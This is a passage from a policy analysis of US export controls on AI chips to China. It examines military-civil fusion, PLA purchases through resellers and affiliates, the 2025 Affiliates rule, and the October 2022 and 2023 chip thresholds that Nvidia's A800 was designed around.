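Even partial fusion may be enough to defeat screening. Suppose 10,000 Chinese organisations want AI chips and 500 of them do some work for the PLA. American sellers check carefully and recognise 80% of the military suppliers, but they also wrongly suspect 10% of the civilian buyers. They turn away 400 military suppliers and 950 civilian buyers, and 100 military suppliers get their chips. If fusion had gone only half as far, there would be 250 military suppliers and 50 would get through. The PLA would have fewer suppliers to choose from, but it might need only one. The checks would also look worse to everyone else, because about 83% of the buyers turned away would be civilian, up from 70%.

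Patchy fusion makes military suppliers rarer, but not necessarily easier to find. McFaul and colleagues still don't recommend that Washington cut off everyone. They want it to invest in detailed assessments of individual organisations, and warn that blanket restrictions on research with Chinese universities could hurt American science. Bresnick said the "sledgehammer approach" had momentum "because it's easy", according to CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*.

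How well screening works depends partly on how many chips the army wants. A small company that no American has heard of could easily buy a few dozen GPUs to train a drone to recognise vehicles, and screening will probably miss some orders of that size even if military-civil fusion is patchy. A company with 50 employees and $1 million in capital couldn't order 20,000 chips without attracting attention, and few Chinese organisations could afford that many, so BIS could examine each of them closely. Screening could still fail if a large civilian computing company quietly did work for the PLA on its own machines. CSET's contract notices record what the PLA bought and from whom, but not whose computers did the work, so they can't show how often that happens.

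## How did blocked buyers get chips through resellers and affiliates?

Even after BIS had put a military buyer on a list, the buyer could often still get American chips. It could order them from a reseller, a Chinese company that buys chips or servers and sells them on. It could also buy them through an affiliate, such as a subsidiary or sister company, that BIS hadn't listed. Either way, an American seller that checked the customer's name against the lists would find no match.

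### Intel processors at a military university

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) belongs to the PLA and builds some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, so sellers could easily recognize it as a military customer. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling high-end Xeon processors to NUDT and other military supercomputer centres. Xeons are general-purpose server processors, not AI chips, but a large supercomputer may contain thousands of them.

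The ban ended Intel's direct sales to the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT). Allen's October 2022 CSIS paper, *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, calls it "completely ineffective" against indirect sales, because shell companies bought the chips for the military. NUDT later built new supercomputers that were among the best in the world, and Allen reports that they still used Intel's latest Xeons.

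If that is right, an end-user rule failed to keep chips from a famous buyer that needed a great many of them. A very large order ought to attract attention, but NUDT's suppliers could have split it up. Suppose the university needed 20,000 processors and 40 companies ordered 500 each. Each order would look like a purchase for an ordinary Chinese data centre, and those bought plenty of Xeons. Splitting the order would be harder to hide with a new and expensive AI chip that only a few customers buy in bulk. Allen doesn't name the shell companies or the new machines, or give any quantities, so it isn't clear how the suppliers actually did it.

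Intel doesn't seem to have broken the rules. Allen later wrote in CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* that American companies had "reliably complied" with the restrictions on military users before 2022, and that networks of resellers inside China had just as reliably supplied the military. If so, heavier fines for American companies would have achieved little. But this doesn't show that American sellers had done all they could, because the rules depended on what a seller knew, and a company could comply without finding out where its chips ended up.

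### 97 chips in the purchase records

The Chinese military's own published records provide better evidence of sales through resellers. *Silicon Twist* (June 2022), by Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at CSET, identifies 24 public contracts in purchase records from 2020 in which PLA units and state arms makers ordered 97 AI chips. Most of the purchases were for GPUs. Others were for FPGAs, which the customer can reprogram after manufacture, or ASICs, which are designed for one particular job. Four American companies, Nvidia, Xilinx (now part of AMD), Intel and Microsemi, designed nearly all of the 97 chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea made them.

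Seven Chinese intermediaries won all 24 contracts. One, Sitonholy, was an Nvidia partner and won a contract for Titan V graphics cards in April 2020, according to The Epoch Times' *How the Chinese Military Is Buying American AI Chips* (2022). None of the seven was on the Entity List or the Military End User List. CSET concluded that probably none of the 97 chips had needed a licence from the United States or any other government, because of gaps in the rules at the time.

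As far as anyone can tell, these sales weren't smuggling. The suppliers could have openly bought the chips and sold them to the army, and the army published the contracts.

CSET also searched the public records for orders of high-end AI chips from Chinese designers, such as Huawei's HiSilicon, Sugon and Hygon, and found none. Allen later said the result showed that every purchase of AI chips specified American products, a slightly stronger claim than CSET's "nearly all". Both versions suggest that in 2020 the PLA preferred American AI chips to any Chinese ones, at least for the work it put out to public tender.

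### How big was the sample?

CSET describes its sample as 66,000 purchase records and Allen writes of 21,088 contracts, but both are describing the same collection. CSET's earlier study, *Harnessed Lightning*, explains that researchers gathered 66,207 notices from 30 March to 1 December 2020. Most of these didn't record a purchase, because military buyers also published notices to announce what they needed, ask suppliers for information, invite bids, or change or cancel earlier announcements. Only 21,086 notices announced that a supplier had won a contract, two fewer than Allen's figure. One of the study's authors rounded the number to 21,000 in Breaking Defense (2021).

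| PLA and state arms makers, April–November 2020 | Number |
|---|---|
| Notices of all kinds | 66,207 |
| Notices announcing a contract | 21,086 |
| Contracts open to the public | 18,354 |
| Public contracts for AI chips | 24 |
| AI chips in those contracts | 97 |

About one public contract in 765 was therefore for AI chips. This is a better comparison than 24 out of 66,207, because a single purchase could produce several notices. But it is still a poor measure of how important the chips were, since the other contracts covered items as different as combat drones, ball bearings and toilet seats.

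The 97 chips would fill only about 12 AI servers, which commonly hold eight GPUs each. A research group could train a model to recognise vehicles on one such server, but a leading AI laboratory would need far more computing power. If the PLA had bought no other American AI chips in 2020, Washington might reasonably have decided that these purchases didn't justify cutting off the whole country.

The real number was almost certainly higher. About a quarter of the notices were confidential or secret, and CSET thought the most expensive AI projects were probably among them. The public contracts for AI equipment of all kinds were small, averaging $240,000 among those with a listed value. Contract notices also included very little technical detail, so the researchers could count only the chips they could identify.

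The army could also get chips inside finished products. In November 2020 a unit of the Strategic Support Force, then the PLA's branch for space, cyber and electronic warfare, ordered software for processing foreign-language text from Nanjing Glaucus-Tech. The company's products use Nvidia processors, including the Tesla P40, a data-centre GPU. CSET doesn't report whether this order included one. If it did, the army got a GPU through a software order, which a search for GPU contracts would have missed.

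The contracts are good evidence that resellers could supply the PLA without much difficulty. But they record orders rather than deliveries, and they are a poor guide to how much AI computing the PLA had. We can't tell from this evidence whether the true figure was 500 chips or 50,000.

### Would listing the resellers have worked?

BIS could have added the seven suppliers to the Entity List once CSET had found them. CSET compared listing suppliers to whack-a-mole, because chips are hard to track and many other companies could take a listed supplier's place. The purchase records support that view, since the PLA and the arms makers awarded about 82% of their contracts through bidding. A supplier that lost access to American chips would often have had rivals that had already bid for similar work.

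A new listing also does little about chips that are already in China. If BIS lists a reseller that has 200 GPUs in a warehouse, the reseller can still hand them to the army, and BIS may never find out.

However, a small group of researchers found the seven suppliers by reading the notices, which named the winners of public contracts. BIS could have done the same several times a year. Fedasiuk called the matter "a resource problem" and argued that the government needed more analysts who could read Chinese and knew the arms industry. More analysts would probably have caught regular suppliers, though not first-time ones.

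CSET concluded that end-user rules were "likely insufficient" but also rejected an embargo on AI chips. China consumed about a quarter of the world's AI chips, and an embargo would have cost American chip designers billions of dollars a year. CSET warned that the consequences for the industry and for innovation could be "catastrophic". It also thought Taiwan and South Korea, which made most of the chips, would be very hard to persuade to join.

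CSET instead proposed controls based on a chip's technical features, to be agreed with Taiwan and South Korea. A government could require a licence for chips that are useful for training AI systems and review the intended user before each export. As with a country-wide limit, the product would trigger the licence requirement, so the seller would no longer decide whether the customer is military. But officials could approve an application to sell chips to a hospital under CSET's proposal, whereas a country-wide limit with a presumption of denial would normally block that sale.

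But officials can approve the hospital and refuse the army's supplier only if they can tell them apart. A reseller that has deceived an American company may also deceive BIS, unless BIS knows something the company doesn't. CSET's proposal for technical controls therefore depended heavily on its proposal for more analysts. CSET's researchers wrote that these questions involved "too many unknown variables to answer confidently".

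### Chips for the nuclear weapons laboratory

The China Academy of Engineering Physics is China's main institute for nuclear weapons research. The United States put it on an export blacklist in 1997, the year BIS created the Entity List to curb the spread of nuclear weapons. A Wall Street Journal investigation, *China’s Top Nuclear-Weapons Lab Used American Computer Chips Decades After Ban* (Lin and Strumpf, 2023), found from procurement documents that the academy had bought American chips at least a dozen times in two and a half years.

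The chips were ordinary commercial products. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nuclear Lab Uses Intel, Nvidia Chips Despite Ban* lists Intel's Xeon Gold server processors and Nvidia's GeForce RTX cards, which are sold mainly to gamers. Intel and Nvidia couldn't sell directly to the academy, which bought from resellers and online marketplaces such as Taobao, according to TechSpot's *Chinese nuclear-weapons institute uses Intel, Nvidia hardware despite US tech ban*.

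The Journal also found at least 34 of the academy's research papers from the previous decade that mentioned American chips. Data Center Dynamics reports that nuclear experts linked at least seven of them to maintaining nuclear weapons. The papers give some idea of how the academy's scientists used the chips, which is more than CSET could learn from most purchase notices. They don't show how much the chips helped, because the scientists might have been able to do the same calculations on slower computers.

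The academy had been on the list for more than 20 years, yet it still bought American chips much as any Chinese company might. Its purchases therefore can't be blamed on a missing name or a vague definition of a military user. Some of the sales may have broken American law, depending on where the chips were made and how they reached China, but to enforce it, BIS would have had to find one parcel among all those that Chinese online shops send out.

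However, the October 2022 US limit wouldn't have stopped most of these purchases either. As Allen explained, it covered only chips that combined great computing power with very fast connections to other chips, the kind that companies link together in large data centres. China could still buy powerful chips meant for single computers. The academy's purchases are strong evidence that listed buyers can still get chips, but they do little to show that a country-wide limit on the best AI chips would have stopped the academy from getting them. To block gaming cards too, Washington would have had to restrict a product that millions of ordinary people buy.

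### Why a listing didn't cover a subsidiary

Resellers may have no connection to the military buyer, while affiliates are owned by it or share an owner with it. Despite these ties, BIS did not automatically extend the buyer's restrictions to its affiliates until September 2025.

Under what BIS called the "legally distinct" standard, listing a company also covered its branches but not its separately registered subsidiaries, unless BIS listed those too. For example, if BIS listed a radar maker in Nanjing, the listing covered its branch office in Chengdu, even if the branch traded under another name, because a branch is legally part of the company. The listing did not cover a software company that the radar maker wholly owned, even if the two shared a building, because the software company was registered as a separate legal person.

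An American seller could therefore send GPUs to the software company without an Entity List licence, unless it knew they were meant for the radar maker. Kharon, which advises companies on such risks, quotes BIS guidance that a sale to an agent, front or shell company acting for a listed buyer would probably break the rules. BIS also encouraged sellers to take extra care with any affiliate of a listed company. In practice, the seller was again left to ask the customer what it would do with the chips.

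Adding each subsidiary by name took time. A committee of officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments, and sometimes the Treasury, had to find "specific and articulable facts" against a company and vote to list it before BIS published a rule. By then the radar maker could have registered another software company. BIS wrote in the Federal Register (2025) that it had often needed to issue further rules for affiliates of listed companies, and that there was still a risk that new ones would appear.

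The listing of iFlytek did not by itself cover iFlytek Digital, even before iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in that company. A seller who found only iFlytek on the list would have learned little about iFlytek Digital, which became a major military supplier. But iFlytek Digital's army contracts don't show that it bought American chips for iFlytek or the army.

Huawei's chip manufacturing partners spend much larger sums, though on factory equipment rather than finished chips. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, the Chinese chip factories linked to Huawei would be the world's second-largest buyer of chip-making equipment, after Taiwan's TSMC, if counted together with SMIC and CXMT, which work closely with Huawei. More than half of the equipment comes from American companies. A factory can be very useful to Huawei without being its subsidiary, so a rule based on ownership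 would miss some of these links.

SemiAnalysis considers the Entity List "easily circumvented" but thinks Washington can fix it. It suggests, among other things, that Washington claim authority over foreign-made equipment with any American content, instead of applying the usual 25% threshold. That would help when a listed factory buys from a foreign supplier, but it wouldn't help suppliers identify which unlisted factories are working for Huawei.

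### The 50% rule

On 29 September 2025 BIS replaced the old standard with the Affiliates rule, which automatically applied Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by companies on that list. The rule did the same for restrictions on owners on the Military End User List and on some owners under Treasury sanctions. BIS took the 50% threshold from the Treasury's long-standing sanctions practice so that companies could use checks they already had.

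BIS adds together the shares of all listed owners. Suppose that Company A and Company B are both on the Entity List, and that none of the other owners in this example has any connection with a listed company:

| Company | Who owns it | Does the rule cover it? | Combined stake of A and B, direct and indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A 35%, B 15%, others 50% | Yes | 50% |
| D | C 50%, others 50% | Yes | 25% |
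| E | A 49%, others 51% | No | 49% |
| F | E 100% | No | 49% |

The first two rows follow a BIS example. Neither A nor B owns half of C, but together they do. D is covered because C, now restricted itself, owns half of it. Kharon describes the calculation as resetting at each level. As a result, the rule covers D, in which A and B together have an effective stake of only 25% (50% of 50%), but not F, in which A has an effective stake of nearly 50%.

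If C's owners, A and B, face different restrictions, the stricter ones apply to C. In BIS's example, sellers to A need a licence for everything under American export law, and their applications face a presumption of denial. Sellers to B need a licence only for goods on the Commerce Control List, and their applications get a case-by-case review. Sellers to C must follow A's terms, and would have to even if A owned 15% of C and B owned 35%.

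The sharp threshold is easy to apply but can also be avoided easily. A listed company that owns 60% of a subsidiary could cut its stake to 49% by selling 11% to a friendly investor. The subsidiary might keep the same managers and keep sharing its computers with the parent. BIS partly allowed for this. It told sellers to treat a large minority stake or shared directors as a warning sign, and it could still list such a company by name. It also asked whether the threshold should be lower.

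The automatic rule also didn't cover a company that a listed company controlled through contracts or appointments without owning half of it. The rule worked only downwards, from a listed owner to the companies it owned, so it didn't cover a listed company's unlisted parent or that parent's other subsidiaries. It wouldn't have covered an independent reseller that supplied the army, or iFlytek Digital if iFlytek really had sold its shares.

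The biggest change for sellers was that they became responsible for knowing who owned their customers. A company that took care but was deceived by a customer hadn't broken the military end-use rule. The Affiliates rule created strict liability, so a company could be penalised for an unlicensed sale even if it hadn't known who owned the customer. If a seller knew that a listed company owned part of a customer but couldn't find out how much, it had to settle the question, apply for a licence or find an exception that applied.

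This gave sellers a strong reason to investigate, and who owns a company is a narrower question than whether it does any work for the army. But BIS acknowledged that some countries offer little reliable information about who owns private companies. Its public screening list would also become incomplete, because it would leave out affiliates restricted only through their owners. A large American chip company could pay for an ownership database, but a small distributor might stop selling to Chinese customers it couldn't check.

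The Wire China (2025) estimated that the rule had added more than 20,000 companies to those under Entity List restrictions. Not all were Chinese, since listed companies and their affiliates can be anywhere outside the United States. BIS expected few requests to sell to them. When it later suspended the rule for a year, it estimated that it would receive 245 fewer licence applications, or about one for every 80 companies. Many of the 20,000 may never have bought American technology. For the others, BIS seems to have assumed that sellers would usually give up the sale, a reasonable assumption because applications for listed buyers generally face a presumption of denial.

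### Six weeks in force

The Affiliates rule was in force from 29 September to 9 November 2025, and a temporary licence exempted some transactions during those six weeks. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, the United States agreed to suspend the rule for a year. In exchange, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2025), China suspended the worldwide controls it had announced on 9 October on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for products such as magnets and electronics.

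BIS had arranged for the rule to return automatically on 10 November 2026. The day before, its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed the return until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) presented the extension as part of the trade truce between the two countries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had signalled the extension in September, while Washington and Beijing tried to reach a broader deal.

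At the same time, China's Ministry of Commerce suspended its own restrictions on 16 American organisations for another two months from 10 November, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). China had put the organisations on a list in April 2025 that barred Chinese companies from sending them dual-use goods.

The rule was in force for only six weeks, too short a time to show whether sellers could trace ownership well enough or whether listed companies would find ways around the threshold. The United States suspended it as part of a trade deal and brought back the old standard, even though BIS had concluded in September 2025 that the old standard didn't adequately protect national security.

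In early December 2026, the software company in Nanjing can therefore buy American goods on the same terms as before, unless BIS has listed it by name or it is acting as a front for the radar maker. If the Affiliates rule returns in January, the radar maker will have had more than 15 months since BIS first published the rule to reduce its stake in the company below 50%.

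## What did the October 2022 rule change, and was military-civil fusion the reason?

In late August 2022, the US government told two American chip designers, Nvidia and AMD, by letter that they now needed a licence to sell their most powerful AI chips in China or Russia. Nvidia disclosed its letter to investors on 31 August. Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* quoted the filing, which listed the A100 (then Nvidia's main data-centre GPU), the forthcoming H100, and any computer containing either. The requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both computing performance and the speed of its connections to other chips. AMD could no longer sell its MI250 in China but believed that its MI100 was unaffected, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market*.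 McGregor (2022), in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*, reported that Nvidia stood to lose up to $400 million in sales.

The government told Nvidia it wanted to address the risk that the chips would reach a "military end use" or "military end user", according to the filing quoted in TechTarget's *Nvidia now needs special license to export AI chips to China*. Those are the terms of section 744.21, the military end-use rule. *Trade Matters* (2022), a newsletter from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, traced the letter to BIS's power under that section to inform a company that the risk of military use is too high. BIS rarely used such letters, but this time it applied the power to every customer in two countries. The first country-wide limit on AI chips was therefore legally a use of the old rule about military buyers.

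A letter binds only the company that receives it, so another designer with a chip as fast as the A100 could have kept selling it in China. Critics also pointed out that Chinese chip designers would gain the customers that Nvidia and AMD had lost, and with them the money to catch up. Five weeks later, BIS published a rule that dealt with both problems.

### The rule of 7 October

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) added two entries to the Commerce Control List, 3A090 for chips above a set level of performance and 4A090 for computers that contain them. From 21 October, anyone who exported these products to China, or transferred them within China, needed a licence. The bureau said it would review most applications under a presumption of denial. Gregory Allen, in his October 2022 paper for CSIS, described the licence requirement as a ban in practice. The requirement applied even to an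 American company running a data centre in China.

For the best chips, BIS also closed the gap that had let a GPU travel from a Taiwanese factory to a Chinese army institute without a licence. A new foreign direct product rule extended American law to foreign-made chips above the thresholds if certain American software or technology had gone into them, or if the factory depended on such technology. The seller also had to know that the chips were going to China, on their own or inside another product, but did not need to know who would use them. The destination country is harder for a reseller to hide than a contract with the army.

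BIS expected the new requirements for advanced chips and computers to bring in about 1,600 licence applications a year, compared with the two or three a year it had been receiving under the military end-use rule. The applications would let officials see orders they had not been seeing, even if they refused most of them.

BIS also kept using the older types of rule. The same document contains an end-use rule for supercomputers, which requires a licence for a long list of products if the seller knows they will go into a very large Chinese machine. BIS expected this rule to produce five extra licence applications a year. For 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, BIS extended American law to more foreign-made goods. These organisations included the National University of Defense Technology, iFlytek and several surveillance technology companies. Chinese owners of A100s that had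 arrived legally before the rule could keep using them and still get repairs and software updates.

### Two tests for a chip

A chip needed a licence only if it met two tests, one for connections and one for processing.

The connection test measured how fast data could move between the chip and other chips, excluding ordinary memory. The threshold was 600 gigabytes a second, combined across both directions. Fast connections matter most when hundreds or thousands of chips work on one problem, because they must keep exchanging results.

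For the processing test, BIS multiplied the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. The threshold was 4,800, which a chip reaches with 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Without multiplying by bits, the same chip would look twice as powerful with 8-bit numbers as with more precise 16-bit numbers, because it works faster at the lower precision.

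The A100 only just meets both tests. Nvidia's data sheet lists 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 624 trillion at 8 bits, and multiplying either number of trillions by its number of bits gives 4,992. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for data in which many values are zero, but BIS told companies to ignore those. The chip's fast link runs at 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the threshold. BIS evidently built the tests around the A100, as it had in the August letter.

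Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of the A100 for Chinese customers. A Chinese distributor's specifications listed its link speed as 400 gigabytes a second, according to a Reuters story carried by Euronews (2022). A Nvidia spokesperson said the chip met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". The second point mattered because the rule also covered any chip that could be reprogrammed to reach 600 gigabytes a second. The A800 had gone into production in the third quarter of 2022, so Nvidia probably worked from the August letter, which already described both tests.

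| | Threshold | A100 | A800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection speed, gigabytes a second | 600 | 600 | 400 |
| Processing, trillions of operations × bits | 4,800 | 4,992 | 4,800 or more |
| Licence needed for China from October 2022? | Both tests met | Yes | No |
| Licence needed for China after the October 2023 revision? | Processing test alone is enough | Yes | Yes |

The A800's connection to other chips was a third slower than the A100's, but its processing power was still above the rule's threshold. The slower connection hardly matters for a job that fits on a single chip. It matters more for training a large model on thousands of chips, though how much depends on how often the chips exchange data.

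### Every buyer, but not every chip

The October 2022 limit was country-wide because it applied to every buyer in China, but it did not cover every AI chip. The invented hospital-scan company needed a licence for 2,000 A100s, which BIS would normally have refused. It could order 2,000 A800s without a licence, as long as the seller had no reason to think the company was a military end user. Nvidia told investors in its *2023 Annual Report* that it was offering Chinese customers alternatives outside the new requirements, "such as our new A800 offering".

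For chips below the thresholds, sellers still had to screen their customers under the old rules, and some of the old gaps remained. The A800 falls within 3A991, the lower entry that has been on the military end-use rule's list since 2020. Selling A800s to an army institute from a warehouse in California would therefore have required a licence. Selling them to it directly from Taiwan apparently would not have, because the new foreign direct product rule covered only chips above the thresholds. BIS had restricted such sales to the 28 listed organisations, but not to the army in general.

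### The 2023 revision

On 17 October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security revised the thresholds. It announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* that it was dropping the connection-speed test and keeping the licence requirement for all of China. A data-centre chip with a processing score of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, however slowly it connected to other chips. The new rule covered the A800 and the H800, a similar reworking of the H100. Fortune (2023) described Nvidia's approach as "a clever tweak" followed by a new label for the Chinese market.

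The changes were due to take effect in mid-November. On 23 October, however, the government told Nvidia that they applied immediately to its data-centre products with a score of 4,800 or more, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). The products named were the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S.

Without a further test, Nvidia could have moved on to smaller chips. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS wanted to stop companies from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones of the same total power, so it added a measure called performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. For example, a chip that scores 4,800 and covers 800 square millimetres has a density of 6. If the designer splits it into three chips that score 1,600 each, all three pass the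 main processing test, but each has a third of the area, so the density is still 6. All three would need a licence because BIS set the density limit at 5.92 for chips that score at least 1,600.

BIS put chips with somewhat lower scores or densities into a middle category. Before selling these, sellers had to notify the government, which would decide within 25 days whether the sale could go ahead or needed a licence. BIS exempted many consumer chips, though sellers had to give notice of a few high-end gaming products. It also extended the limits to foreign branches of Chinese companies.

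BIS said it tightened the thresholds because some chips below the 2022 limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", as Export Compliance Daily quotes the rule. Nvidia had done nothing illegal. A limit based on a chip's measurements removes most of the guesswork about customers, but manufacturers know exactly where the limit is and can design chips that fall just below it. In this case, BIS took about a year to respond.

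### What BIS wrote about fusion

In its introduction to the whole 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that China had mobilised vast resources to modernise its armed forces, including by carrying out its military-civil fusion strategy. BIS therefore offered fusion as one reason for the chip limits, but it didn't explain in that passage why it could no longer rely on screening buyers.

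BIS cited military-civil fusion in the part of the rule about chipmaking. Under the older rules, an American engineer who maintained machines in a Chinese chip factory generally needed a licence only if he knew that the work was contributing to, say, a missile programme. But the same production line might make chips for both phones and missiles, and the engineer might never learn where they went. BIS wrote that fusion "makes it more difficult to tell which items are made for restricted end uses" and so weakened controls that depended on knowledge. It therefore required Americans to get a licence to support the most advanced chip production in China, even when they couldn't determine what the chips were for.

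In the part about AI chips, by contrast, BIS mostly listed what it said China was doing with advanced computing: speeding up military decisions and logistics, running autonomous systems, jamming radar, designing nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and monitoring its own citizens. It mentioned diversion to the military mainly as a reason for requiring a licence before Chinese companies sent certain of their own chip designs abroad for manufacture.

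The argument about the engineer applies equally to a company selling GPUs, which is in much the same position when it asks a reseller who the final customer is. But quoting the "more difficult to tell" sentence as the reason for the limit on AI chips goes beyond what the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote. Officials themselves linked the chip controls to military-civil fusion a year later, when BIS announced the revision. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said the controls confronted threats from the Chinese government's "military-civil fusion strategy", and Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, said much the same.

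Allen had made the full argument in a CSIS paper within days of the 2022 rule. He wrote that fusion tied commercial industry so closely to the army that the United States could not effectively target the Chinese military without also targeting commercial companies. In his summary, the administration was telling Beijing roughly that if China's policy is fusion, the only realistic way to prevent military use is to end all sales. His main evidence was that military supercomputer builders had kept getting Intel's Xeon processors after a 2015 ban.

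That message is Allen's paraphrase, not an official's statement, and he traces the policy to more than military-civil fusion. He says other grievances also brought Washington to this point, including corporate espionage, forced technology transfer, abuses in Xinjiang, the suppression of democracy in Hong Kong and AI-enabled surveillance.

### "As large of a lead as possible"

On 16 September 2022, between the letters and the rule, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, described the administration's technology strategy at a conference on emerging technologies. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, said export controls had previously worked on a "sliding scale" that required the United States to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He said this was no longer enough, and that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible"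 in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

Sullivan didn't mention military-civil fusion, but he did say that advances in computing were driving "advanced military modernization efforts". He also said that the 2022 sanctions had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in its military equipment. He concluded that export controls could impose costs on an adversary and, over time, weaken its forces, as well as prevent harmful sales.

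An American policy of keeping the largest possible lead would justify a country-wide limit even without military-civil fusion. Even if the Chinese army had no contact with civilian companies, a thousand A100s sold to a Chinese search engine would help Chinese engineers build better AI models, and the American lead would shrink a little. The seller wouldn't need to ask whether the search engine had army customers, because the answer wouldn't affect whether the sale was allowed.

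The two arguments amount to the same thing if fusion is complete. Sullivan wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that China has "no meaningful separation between the military and civilian realms", and that civilian breakthroughs therefore flow directly to the security services and armed forces. If that is true, a lead over Chinese industry is also a lead over the Chinese military. But CNAS and CSET found that fusion was much patchier. Their evidence suggests that slowing all of Chinese AI would slow a good deal of work that the military never uses.

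US law also makes the two aims hard to separate. In the 2023 revision, the Bureau of Industry and Security cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which treats leadership in science, technology and manufacturing as a requirement of national security. So an official could seek the largest possible lead and honestly describe that aim as national security.

### China's reply and the charge of containment

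China's government rejected the military explanation. On 8 October 2022, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its technological dominance and hold back Chinese companies. In an opinion piece for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, Lamb (2022) responded to Sullivan's September speech by blaming American strategy on an "ideological Cold War mentality".

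Allen, who was broadly sympathetic to the rule, provides some of the best support for the charge of containment. He described a new policy of "actively strangling large segments of the Chinese technology industry" and said the intent was "to kill". He identified four chokeholds: AI chips, the software for designing them, the machines for making them and the parts for those machines. But he did not think Washington was trying to push China into a recession, as it had tried to do to Russia with technology controls.

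### What would each aim have required?

The design of the rule is better evidence of its purpose than official statements are, because different aims would have led BIS to write different rules. The statements can't settle whether military-civil fusion was the reason, since the administration had several aims and good reasons to emphasise the military one.

BIS would have wanted to require a licence for sales to every buyer in China if it believed that nobody could identify the army's suppliers, but also if it wanted to slow Chinese AI in general. The requirement therefore doesn't help to decide between these two explanations.

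The thresholds are more revealing, because the test for fast connections fits a worry about very large machines much better than an effort to stop small purchases like the 97 chips in CSET's records. A group using only a few chips can manage with modest links. BIS also left army buyers able to get A800s from Taiwan, which doesn't fit an effort to stop small purchases either. Very large machines can simulate nuclear explosions, which is a purely military concern, and can also train the most capable general AI models.

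The A800 also fits poorly with Sullivan's argument. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had wanted only the largest possible lead, it had little reason to leave Chinese companies a chip that kept most of the A100's power. BIS later described its approach as "calibrated", meaning that it had also tried not to interfere unduly with trade. That may be the full explanation, but BIS may also have underestimated how easily Nvidia could slow down the link between chips.

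Fusion alone doesn't explain the presumption of denial either. It gives BIS a reason to take the decision away from sellers, who can't see a customer's army contracts. But officials have intelligence reports and could have approved sales to a hospital while refusing the army's supplier, which is roughly what CSET had proposed in June 2022. To refuse nearly everyone, BIS had to believe either that its own officials couldn't tell military buyers from civilian ones, which is an argument about fusion, or that even civilian sales did some harm, which is closer to Sullivan's argument.

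Even a purely military policy would have needed some of the limits on chipmaking equipment, so they do not prove that the goal was economic containment. If China could not buy A100s but could buy the machines to make something similar, the limit on chips would have lasted only until Chinese factories caught up. Critics had seen this weakness in the August letters.

Even so, BIS went further than it needed to just to protect the limit on AI chips. It restricted equipment for advanced memory as well as logic chips, and Allen thought it was trying to shut down the most advanced production lines of SMIC and YMTC, China's leading makers of logic and memory chips. SMIC was already making 14-nanometre chips, and Apple had recently considered using YMTC's memory in iPhones sold in China. BIS justified the memory restrictions by saying that advanced memory has significant military and intelligence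 uses, but so do many commercial products. Pushing factories below the level they had already reached is easier to explain by Sullivan's aim than by the difficulty of identifying military customers.

BIS was more lenient towards chip factories in China whose owners had their headquarters in the United States or certain allied countries, and would review applications to send them equipment case by case. It might have trusted these owners to stay out of military-civil fusion, or it might have wanted to hold back only Chinese competitors. BIS made no such exception for AI chips, so an American company's data centre in China faced the same presumption of denial as a Chinese one. This could be because a data centre can rent its computers to local customers, but BIS didn't give that reason.

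Surveillance and human rights explain much less of the design. The Bureau of Industry and Security named protecting human rights among its reasons for refusing licences, and the 28 organisations included Megvii, SenseTime and Yitu, all known for facial recognition. But facial recognition software can run on chips far below the thresholds. If surveillance had been the main concern, restricting cheaper chips for police forces and their suppliers would have worked better.

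The evidence better fits a narrow charge of containment, that the United States wanted to slow China's progress in large-scale computing and advanced chipmaking and accepted that this would hurt civilian companies too. The broader charge, that Washington wanted to hold back the whole Chinese economy, also goes too far. The limits left out most of the chips used in phones, cars and home computers, and in 2023 BIS added an exemption for consumer products.

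Fusion also doesn't explain the timing well. It had been China's national strategy since 2015, and when BIS tightened its rules in response in 2020, it left almost all sales of AI chips alone. Something else must have changed by the autumn of 2022. CSET had published its evidence on resellers in June, though BIS could have dealt with part of that problem through a narrower rule. Officials had also seen from the measures against Russia how far export controls could reach. In September, Sullivan called computing a "force multiplier" and said the United States could no longer settle for a modest lead in it. The new value officials placed on computing power probably explains the timing better than fusion does, but fusion gave them a reason to think they couldn't protect the US lead by screening buyers one at a time.

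## Why did the limits follow Chinese companies abroad?

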